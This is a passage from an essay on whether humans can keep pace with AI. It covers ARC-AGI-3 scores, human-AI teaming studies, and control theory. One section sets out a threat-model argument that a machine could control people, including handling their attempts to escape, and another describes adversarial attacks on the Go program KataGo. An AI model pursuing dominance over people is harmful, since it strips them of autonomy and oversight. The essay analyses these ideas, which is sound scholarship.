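It also matters who or what adapts, and over what period. Marta adapts within her life when she learns the ferry timetable, while a society adapts over generations by passing on what people have learned. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved to death in the Australian interior while eating a fern called nardoo. The Yandruwandha people who lived there ate it safely because they had inherited a way of preparing it. People also adapt their surroundings to themselves, for example by building a higher bridge.

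Machines have rough counterparts to all of these. A language model can pick up a new rule from a conversation even though its parameters stay fixed. Its developers can pass on what one version learned by using its output to train the next. Waymo adapts the surroundings to its taxis, in a sense, by mapping a district before sending them there. Someone who is good at one kind of adapting may be bad at another. Burke and Wills, for example, couldn't feed themselves, though they were hardly less intelligent than the people who could have fed them.

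The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a way to measure adaptability within a single learner in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Three quantities enter into it besides the skill itself:

- *Prior knowledge* is what the learner already knew about the task at the start.
- *Experience* is what it takes in while learning.
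- *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the test goes beyond what the learner could have worked out from practice alone.

In simplified form, efficiency at a given level of skill is difficulty divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. Chollet measures these quantities as information, but counting trials is enough to show how the measure works.

Suppose Marta and a program both learn a new card game until they win 60% of the time. Marta needs 10 games and the program needs 10,000. If we count only these games, she has learned a thousand times as efficiently. But Marta has played cards since childhood. If her earlier knowledge was worth 990 games, her total is 1,000 and she is only ten times as efficient. If it was worth 9,990 games, they are equally efficient.

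The difficulty of the test also affects the comparison. Suppose the program had practised on much the same deals it met in the test, while Marta faced a changed rule. We might rate the difficulty at 0.1 for the program and 0.5 for her. If we put her prior knowledge at 990 games, her efficiency is 0.5/1,000 and the program's is 0.1/10,000, so she is fifty times as efficient.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many card games would equal the experience gained in a childhood. Chollet's practical solution is to build tests that require only knowledge nearly everybody has, such as the fact that objects persist and can collide.

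### Games without instructions

The latest of these tests is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games made by Chollet and his colleagues (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Each game, or *environment*, shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers checked that random play would almost never get past the first level, which is deliberately easy.

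The foundation tested whether people could solve the games by bringing members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and each had one attempt at a game they had not seen before. If fewer than two of them finished a game, the designers revised or dropped it.

The ARC Prize Foundation's claim that people solve 100 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 games means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person finishes them all. On the 25 public games, the records in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one of these games finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. The private games, which the foundation uses for official scores,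 are harder.

The score depends on how many actions the machine needs compared with people. For each level, the testers divide the median number of actions among the people who completed it by the number the machine used, then square the result. If people typically need 10 actions and the machine needs 20, it gets 25 per cent of the credit for that level. The testers stop a machine once it has used five times as many actions as people. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A machine that completed only the first three levels would score 40 per cent if it needed as many actions as people, and 10 per cent if it needed twice as many.

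When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. In July, Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8 to 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent, and 99.9 per cent with a different setup.

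### How a model can score both 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

The two scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. With the Standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after each move, except for the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older material when there is too much of it.

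Memory mattered more than longer reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 per cent using the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its score on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it treats them all alike. The old record of 7.8 per cent came from that harness and Astra's 99.9 per cent did not, so comparing the two is misleading. For a comparison with people, though, the higher score seems more relevant, since the people tested in San Francisco kept their memories between moves. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when OpenAI announced a similar jump for an earlier model, Chollet responded that general settings are fair if they are open to all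 of a company's customers and were not developed for this test.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's staff had expected even a machine that solved the games to need much more trial and error than people do. Astra wrote itself compact notes about where the objects were and what each control did, and it rarely wasted a move once it had worked out the rules. The result is more impressive because the designers had kept only games that people could solve.

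The result is harder to interpret as evidence of adaptability in Chollet's sense, because the score counts only the experience a player gains during the game. It leaves out what the model learned in training and the time it spends thinking, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes. People bring prior knowledge too, and some participants had surely played a lot of video games, but a developer can train a model on millions of similar puzzles.

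The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, which use still grids. When its staff gave Google's Gemini 3 one of those puzzles, written only as numbers, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the puzzles normally use, although nobody had given it that information.

A similar worry applies to ARC-AGI-3, because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder reports that the model improved much less on a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. It did well on a puzzle with familiar rules, but worse than an older Claude model on one that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks we would expect this if the model had trained on games of the same type. The official ARC-AGI-3 games are also private, so Astra cannot simply have memorised the solutions, but some of its apparent adaptation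 may have come from earlier practice with similar games.

Some of the low scores in March may also have had little to do with adaptability. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes them to problems with perception rather than planning, and people have the advantage of seeing a picture. *ARC-AGI-3* disputes that explanation. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers at Duke University had built, so it could evidently perceive the grid. In another game, it scored zero with or without the harness.

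### What a few minutes of play leave out

The median attempt by a person lasted 7.4 minutes, but much human adaptation takes years, as when somebody learns a trade or settles in a foreign country. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed once it is in use, so what it learns after that lasts only as long as its notes. Its developers can make up for this by training new versions, which raised the best score on the Standard harness from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months. But the developers chose what to train for, so the improvement was partly a human achievement.

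The games also require no body, and their designers made them turn-based so that quick reactions would not matter. They contain no other people who change their minds, break agreements or vote for a new government. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed rules and goals, that they lack the open-endedness of the real world, and that Astra's result does not show it to be an artificial general intelligence.

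Landgrebe and Smith could therefore call each game a logic system and keep their view of complex systems. The result is harder to reconcile with their claim that nobody can model, at any level of accuracy, the intelligence a parrot uses to solve an unfamiliar problem without trial and error. Astra solves unfamiliar problems with less trial and error than most people need. To keep that claim, they would have to argue that a coloured grid is not the kind of problem they meant.

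### Learning from a stronger player

The board game Go shows how people adapt once machines are clearly better. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, four games to one. Lee retired three years later and called AI an entity that cannot be defeated.

Other professional Go players kept playing and improved. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. A smaller gap meant a better move. Professionals made clearly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more new moves, meaning ones nobody had played before in the same sequence,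 and these were better than new moves had been in the past.

Some of this was surely imitation, since the program gives high scores to players who copy its moves. But players had to understand the moves well enough to keep playing sensibly once a game left the memorised part. So the professionals did adapt, and quite quickly, though the best programs still beat all of them in ordinary play.

A few years later, people did find a way to win. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, while keeping KataGo's parameters fixed. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games. Its main method was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. The attacker was otherwise a poor player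 that ordinary amateurs could beat.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. In early 2023 he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against each defended program.

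A program can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that a person can learn to exploit, and years of work may not remove it. But a machine found the weakness that Pelrine exploited, after playing an enormous number of games against an opponent that could not learn from its defeats. Pelrine understood the trick and applied it. People would have a much harder time finding such weaknesses unaided in a system that its owners kept changing and would not let them practise on.

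### The argument from innovation

The legal scholar Frank Fagan (2022), in *The Un-Modeled World*, offers a more general reason for confidence. He is answering philosophers who fear that technology will turn people into objects to be managed. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine can learn to predict something only if it can detect a pattern, and only if the pattern continues to hold in similar circumstances.
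2. People keep innovating, which breaks old patterns and changes the circumstances.
3. So machines will always make mistakes about some of what people do.
4. So machines can never completely master human life.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and Fagan illustrates it with prisons. Suppose a model has learned that larger prison yards reduce violence. If prisoners start keeping their distance from one another during a pandemic, a larger yard may no longer make any difference. In other cases the data never existed. For example, if judges locked up every taller-than-average defendant, nobody could learn how those defendants behave on parole.

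The second premise is close to Popper's point that nobody can predict future knowledge. Fagan also supports the premise with quantum physics, arguing that truly spontaneous actions have no input from which a machine could compute them. This adds little, because an event can lack a cause without being an innovation. If Marta's choice of the bus depended on the decay of an atom, it would be unpredictable, but she would not have invented anything.

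Fagan expects machines to take over the areas of law that hardly change, while people remain central in the others and move on to something new whenever an area settles. That may well happen, but it depends on how long machines take to learn what is new.

His own example shows why. If the Go champion Ke Jie changed the rules so that players could capture stones only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat AlphaGo until it had retrained. But in 2017 AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and within a day it beat champion programs at all three. It played millions of games against itself, which makes it a very inefficient learner by Chollet's measure, but at that speed Ke Jie would still lose his advantage within a day.

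Fagan considers a machine that keeps updating itself, but argues that its ability to adapt is "anchored to the moment of its creation", so it too will become obsolete in ways nobody imagined. This reasonably describes a model that nobody retrains, though even such a model can improvise. When ARC Prize let Astra write its own software during one of the public games, Astra started with a program for finding its way through a maze, and later added one for combat and another for predicting where the guards would walk. Fagan would need a reason to think that people are not anchored in the same way, since nobody chooses the brain they start with.

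The first premise also applies to people, who need patterns as much as machines do. Neither prison governors nor their software predicted the pandemic, and Fagan admits that people cannot predict the future perfectly either. Step 3 is therefore true of every learner. It would favour people only if they made sense of new situations faster than machines, or if only people innovated.

Machines now innovate as well. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose about one time in ten thousand, and professionals at first thought it was a mistake. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem mathematicians had long failed to solve. If innovation prevents machines from ever fully mastering people, the same reasoning applies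 to people trying to master machines.

Innovation gives an advantage to whoever changes the situation first, until the others learn to deal with the change. People can keep that advantage longest where there are few chances to practise. A program can play a million games of Go overnight, but a government can try out a new tax law only once, on real taxpayers, and may wait years for the results. Needing few trials to learn is a great advantage there, and this used to be a good reason to expect people to do better than machines. Astra needed fewer trials than people did in small games with fixed rules, but nobody has compared them on a tax law.

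## Whether people working with machines keep up with machines alone

A government drafting a tax law doesn't have to choose between its officials and a machine, because the officials can use the machine. Many people expect us to keep our place in this way. An article in The Conversation from about 2013 argued roughly as follows:

1. People have made themselves more capable with tools since the Stone Age, and AI is the latest of these tools.
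2. People understand the world and act in it much better than machines do, and nobody has a real economic incentive to replace them in this.
3. So engineers will go on building machines for the tasks people do badly, and the two will complement each other.
4. So people will not fall behind, and will gradually merge with their machines into a form that is part biological and part artificial.

The claim about incentives has become less plausible, because Waymo now sells taxi rides without drivers and OpenAI is openly trying to build an automated researcher. The first step is true, but it compares people who have tools with people who don't. Testing whether people keep up requires comparing people who use a machine with the same machine working alone. A person who accepts everything the machine produces will always match it, but contributes nothing.

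### Who decides, and what happens without the person

Hybrids differ in who makes the decisions and in what would happen if the person left.

| Form | Example | Who decides | Without the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A clerk with a spreadsheet | The clerk | Nothing happens |
| Adviser | A doctor who sees a program's diagnosis | The doctor, after seeing the advice | The program's diagnosis can stand as the decision |
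| Team with divided tasks | A program settles simple insurance claims and a person settles the rest | Each decides its own cases | The difficult claims pile up, unless the program can handle them too |
| Organisation | A company where programs write and check much of the code | Managers set the goals, and staff and programs decide the details | Work continues until somebody has to set a new goal |
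| Brain implant | A paralysed patient who moves a cursor by thinking | The patient, though software interprets the signals | There are no signals to interpret |
| Full merger | An imagined person whose brain is partly artificial | Perhaps nobody could say which part decides | It depends on how much the biological part still does |

Work can shift in small steps from people working with machines to machines working alone. Suppose Marta, our commuter, works for an insurer. At first, a program adds up her figures. A later version suggests a decision on each claim, and the next settles the simple claims by itself. Marta may find her work easier after each change. But once the program gives a complete answer for every claim, the company can replace her by no longer asking for her opinion.

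### Licklider's symbiosis

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider made the classic case for people working with machines in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), when using a computer still meant handing a problem to a programmer and waiting. He imagines a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates his problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week receives a 20-foot sheet of paper full of numbers, after the battle is over. Licklider wanted computers that people could think with, as they think with a colleague.

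He had recorded how he spent his working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, such as by looking for information or plotting graphs. Once, he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He admitted that one person was a poor sample.

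Licklider proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle very unlikely situations, while computers did the routine work in between. He compared this partnership to the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. He contrasted it with systems that engineers had meant to automate fully, where people did only what the engineers had failed to automate.

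His record of his time also implies a limit on how much such a partnership can gain. If a computer had done the 85 per cent instantly, he would have finished in 15 per cent of the time, almost seven times as fast. A faster computer could not have reduced the time further, because he spent the rest on his own share of the work. A machine that could also do his share would not have this limit.

Licklider thought the partnership was probably only a stage, and conceded that machines alone would do the best thinking in the distant future. A study for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily important thinking by themselves before 1980. He took this to leave five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but said the fifteen might be ten or 500. He also said that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

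### When a person improves on the machine

*Complementarity* means that a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. If the machine is the better of the two, this requires the person to correct more errors than she introduces.

Suppose Marta's program sorts claims into those to pay, those to refuse and those to investigate, and is right 90 per cent of the time. Marta sees its answer and can replace it with her own. She overrides it in 10 per cent of cases and is right in 40 per cent of these, where the program was right in 55 per cent. (In the other 5 per cent, both are wrong.) The accuracy of the pair is

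90 + 10 × (0.40 − 0.55) = 88.5 per cent.

Marta has chosen her cases quite well, since the program does much worse on them than usual. But her own answers to them are worse still, so the company would do better without her. Now suppose that she overrides only 5 per cent of cases and is right in 65 per cent of these, where the program was right in 35 per cent. The accuracy becomes

90 + 5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 91.5 per cent.

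*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general result for decisions with two options. When the machine is more accurate than the person, and they keep any answer they agree on, the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if the person is right more often than wrong when overriding the machine.

They then looked at seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the answer of a real or simulated AI system, and made a final decision. In three studies, the doctors alone were slightly more accurate than the machine, and the pair was more accurate than either. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the doctors, and the pair fell between the two. In one of these, radiologists reading knee scans were right 76 per cent of the time, the machine 80 per cent and the pair 77 per cent. When the machine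 disagreed with them, the radiologists kept their own diagnosis 440 times and were right in only 202 of those cases.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", and suggest that a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts point to doctors trusting themselves too often when they were wrong, rather than deferring too much to the machine. In one study, doctors used short videos to rate the risk of bleeding. They kept a wrong answer 649 times when the machine had the right one, and gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one only 75 times. The other three studies show the same pattern.

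Even a person whose skill stays the same can go from helping to harming as the machine improves. Suppose Marta corrects 80 of every 100 errors a program makes, but also spoils 5 of every 100 correct answers. If the program is right 90 per cent of the time, she adds 8 points and loses 4.5, so the pair reaches 93.5 per cent. If a new version is right 99 per cent of the time, she adds only 0.8 points and loses almost 5, so the pair reaches about 95 per cent, which is worse than the program alone. She stops being useful once the program is right about 94 per cent of the time. To improve on the new version, she would have to override it less often and be able to tell which of her doubts are justified.

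### What experiments with pairs have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two performed best alone (effect size −0.23).

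The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the machine, the pair beat both (effect size 0.46), but when the machine was better, the pair did worse than the machine (−0.54). One study found both results using the same set-up for two tasks, with the machine right 73 per cent of the time in each. People identified birds in photographs correctly 81 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent with the machine's help. They recognised fake hotel reviews only 55 per cent of the time, and 69 per cent with help, which was still 4 points less than the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

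The kind of task mattered too. When people chose among given options, the pairs fell short of the better partner (effect size −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or a picture, the effect was +0.19. That gain could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be. In creative work, a person can supply the idea and let the machine fill in the rest. In most of the decision experiments, both partners answered the whole question and the person then chose between the answers. Only three experiments gave people and machines separate parts of the task in advance.

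Later researchers have questioned how far the average loss applies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no clear loss or gain. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the same experiments and finds that most gave people little chance to find out when the machine was reliable. Pairs tended to do better than either partner alone when the machine explained its answers and people also found out whether the decisions had been right, but they tended to do worse when the machine explained its answers and people never learned the outcome. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so people may need to see some explanations fail before they can use them well.

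In 2021, Han Liu and colleagues tested people paired with machines on three tasks that included out-of-distribution cases, which differ from the data a machine was trained on. The pairs did not beat the machine alone, according to *Confirmation bias*. Three tasks are not many, and the machines were older, but the result goes against a common argument for keeping people involved, that their adaptability should help most with unfamiliar cases.

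Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated this analysis for generative AI, which includes language models and image generators. They covered 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. The pairs again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the machine by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only about 30 papers at each stage.

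In the new analysis, pairs did better when people and machines handled different parts of the work. Dividing the work plausibly caused the improvement, because Marta cannot spoil answers she never reviews, but the analysis does not prove that it did. The division also has to give Marta the parts she does better than the machine, and there may be no such parts left as machines improve.

### How long people were useful in chess

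Chess players have tried working with machines for longer than almost anyone else. In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first event of what Kasparov called advanced chess. Each player had a chess program and a database of millions of games, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. The programs caught both players' tactical mistakes, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

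In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs won it with three computers, beating teams that included strong grandmasters. The amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually rated about 2500. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at getting the computers to look deeply into the right positions. In an essay quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*, he concluded that weak players with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong computer playing alone, or a strong player who used a machine less well.

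It was only one tournament, and a few lucky games may have helped. But Kasparov still held the view in May 2017, when he told an interviewer he thought a person with several programs was better than the strongest program alone. He said it depended on the operator, who did not have to be a very strong player (chess24, 2017).

There is little recent evidence that the human operator still adds anything. The best place to look is correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. Nearly all games in the finals of its world championship now end in draws. Players may no longer improve on their programs, or some may still do so without changing the result, because a good program can hold a draw from almost any reasonable position. A few players still win the occasional game, so the human contribution may not be zero.

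People therefore remained useful in chess for at least eight years after a machine beat the world champion, and perhaps for twenty. Chess may be a poor guide to other work, because its rules never change, so programs can practise indefinitely, and the goal is always checkmate. Licklider expected the human partner to choose the goals and handle rare situations, but chess offers little chance to do either.

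### Research and software in 2026

AI research is much closer to what Licklider had in mind. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that the claim rests on the company's own metrics.

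The company also reported how often people helped its *agents*, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in over half, and the agents had completed the rest without help. This suggests that on many longer tasks people and agents do better together than agents alone. But the figure doesn't show how many of the assisted tasks the agents would have completed anyway, or whether people corrected serious mistakes or only changed details.

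By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a researcher worked. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output. The company says people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system, which is close to Licklider's division of labour. But it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune describes as a system that could choose its own research questions with less human input.

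When machines do more of the work, people have more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of *pull requests* they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The company reached the target after ten months, and by then it attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI.

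The number of pull requests had roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by half. The company mostly closed the gap with automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Throughout the period, human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment. Some may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but these approvals did not correct any mistakes in the code.

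The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. Perhaps the missing human reviews would have caught few serious errors, or the automated reviewers caught them instead. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that works now but will be hard to maintain later. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so others may see smaller changes. Managers set a target for output and human attention ran short, so machines took over reviewing without anyone having to decide that they should.

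### Losing the skill to correct

People who rely on a machine may get worse at the work they are supposed to check. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI to point out *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

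The doctors may have become used to waiting for the machine to show them where to look. But the researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so the two groups of patients may have differed. The doctors also did more colonoscopies in the later period, and may have been more tired or hurried. The study gives good reason to worry about lost skill, but it does not show how much of the drop AI caused.

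Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand pupils in Turkish schools practise mathematics, some with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later test without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of full answers. They did even better in practice, and no worse in the test than pupils who had practised without a chatbot. Professional Go players improved after strong programs appeared, so working with a machine can teach people as well as make them dependent on it.

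Few people worry that calculators have made us slower at long division, but losing a skill matters if the person's remaining job is to correct the machine. In the earlier example, Marta corrected 80 of every 100 errors and raised a program's accuracy from 90 to 93.5 per cent. If lack of practice means that she corrects only 40, while still spoiling 5 of every 100 correct answers, the pair's accuracy drops to 89.5 per cent. The company might then conclude that she had never been needed, although relying on its program had made her worse.

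### Brain implants

Some people hope to avoid these problems by connecting the brain directly to a computer. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, has argued that people will need a much faster connection to keep up with AI.

So far, implants of this kind have mainly helped people with severe paralysis. In January 2026 Neuralink said that 21 people had joined its trials. Its implant lets a person move a cursor or control other devices by thinking about moving. Implants can also restore speech. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on a man whose illness had made his speech almost impossible to understand. They placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speaking, and a computer turned the signals into words with about 97 per cent accuracy. He could hold conversations at about 32 words a minute, while most people speak at around 150. This changes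 a patient's life, but it restores only part of an ability that others already have. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person think faster or better.

A faster connection may not help a healthy person much, because the connection may not be what slows them down. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people act on only about ten bits of information per second. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. The rate is similar in tasks that hardly depend on the fingers, such as memorising a pack of cards. But our senses take in around a billion bits per second, so the slow step seems to be inside the brain, where we select what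 matters and decide what to do. Even if an implant let Marta send a million bits per second, she would not make decisions fast enough to use that capacity.

The implant helped the patient who could hardly speak so much because the connection was the slow step. The figure of ten bits may also leave out something useful. Licklider called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", but added that their nervous systems have very many channels working at once. An implant might one day read some of this activity before it becomes a deliberate decision, for example a vague suspicion that a claim is false. Engineers would then have to find out which of these signals improve on the machine's answer, since Marta's suspicions could be wrong as often as her overrides.

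A full merger would remove the limit by changing the brain itself. Suppose surgeons replaced Marta's brain piece by piece with faster artificial parts that did the same work. Once they had replaced all of it, she could keep up with machines because she would be a machine, though she might no longer be Marta. This would require an accurate emulation of her brain, which nobody can yet produce even for a worm's brain.

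A less drastic merger would add an AI system to her existing brain. If her biological brain has to approve every decision, the combination can decide no faster than she can. If it approves only a few, she has to know when to overrule the AI, as she did when she used the insurer's program at her desk. If it approves none, the AI would make the same decisions outside her head.

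## Whether machine dominance requires a complete model of people

Even if nobody can model Marta, our commuter, completely, machines may still be able to dominate her unless dominance requires a complete model. People often assume that it does. In one online discussion, a contributor argued from experience with computers that living things, unlike machines, do not behave predictably, and so nobody can control them. In *It Isn't Necessary for Any Machine to Fully Model the World*, mirror_truth replied that machines can predict a great deal without modelling everything. The language model GPT-3 wrote most of the reply.

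A more careful defence of the premise might run as follows:

1. To stay in control of people, a machine has to deal with whatever they might do to escape its control.
2. To deal with their actions, it has to know what its own responses would lead to, and for this it needs a model of people.
3. If the model leaves something out, people may find the gap and use it.
4. So only a machine with a complete model can dominate people.

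Step 3 is realistic, since Kellin Pelrine used such a gap to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than he is. Steps 1 and 2 appear to have mathematical support from control theory.

### The law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In 1956 he published the *law of requisite variety*, roughly the principle that a controller needs enough different responses to match the different things that can happen.

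Suppose Marta sets a dial to one of 12 positions, and a machine then turns it. The machine's task is to make the dial end up in as few different places as possible. If it can turn the dial by any number of positions, it can always bring it to the same place. If it can turn the dial only by 0, 3, 6 or 9 positions, the best it can do is limit the dial to three final places. No other set of four turns would do better, because each turn brings only one of Marta's settings to a given place. Four turns can therefore bring at most four settings there, so the 12 settings need at least three final places.

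People can do far more than 12 things, but the law doesn't necessarily require a machine to have an enormous number of responses to control them. The calculation assumes that if the machine always responds in the same way, different actions by Marta lead to different outcomes. This isn't true when she is locked in a room, because she can shout, read or go to sleep and still be there. If her jailer cares only about keeping her in the room, one response, locking the door, deals with nearly everything she might do. He needs further responses only for the few actions that would get her out, such as picking the lock.

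### What a good regulator has to be

The claim in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) bears more directly on step 2. A *regulator* is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady when circumstances vary. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, which may come from various angles and in different wind and light. The hunter's brain is the regulator, the bird and the gun belong to the system it regulates, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

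They measure success by entropy, the average uncertainty about the outcome. The lower the entropy, the better the regulator. (By this measure, a hunter who always misses is as good as one who always hits.) An *optimal* regulator is one that makes the entropy as low as it can be. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another in the same state of the system, and that these lead to different outcomes.
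2. It could then use the response with the more common outcome a little more often. If the two outcomes had occurred 60 and 40 per cent of the time and now occur 70 and 30 per cent of the time, the entropy drops from 0.97 to 0.88 bits.
3. But nothing can lower the entropy of an optimal regulator. So all the responses it uses in any one state must lead to the same outcome.
4. It can therefore drop all but one of them without changing the outcomes. The simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response for each state.

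Conant and Ashby call this list of states and responses a model. A thermostat's model has two entries, heating on when the room is cold and heating off when it is warm. Nobody could use it to predict how warm the room will be at midnight. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that such a list may even give the same response for every state, in which case it contains no information about the system.

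The theorem also does not cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby admit that some regulators may be just as successful without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that their paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematical paper he has seen. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) states that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in the real world.

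In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a result closer to the original paper's title by changing what "model" means. If a system keeps things within the desired limits, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them when its sensors respond. But these beliefs may be trivial. For example, the only belief an observer could attribute to a locked door is that whatever is happening is something it can handle. Any jailer who keeps a prisoner confined therefore has a model of the prisoner in this sense, but the model may be far from complete.

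### What an agent with many goals has to know

A machine that dominated people would need to do more than hold one thing steady. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that can achieve many different multi-step goals must have learned how its surroundings behave, because an observer could work out that behaviour from the agent's choices.

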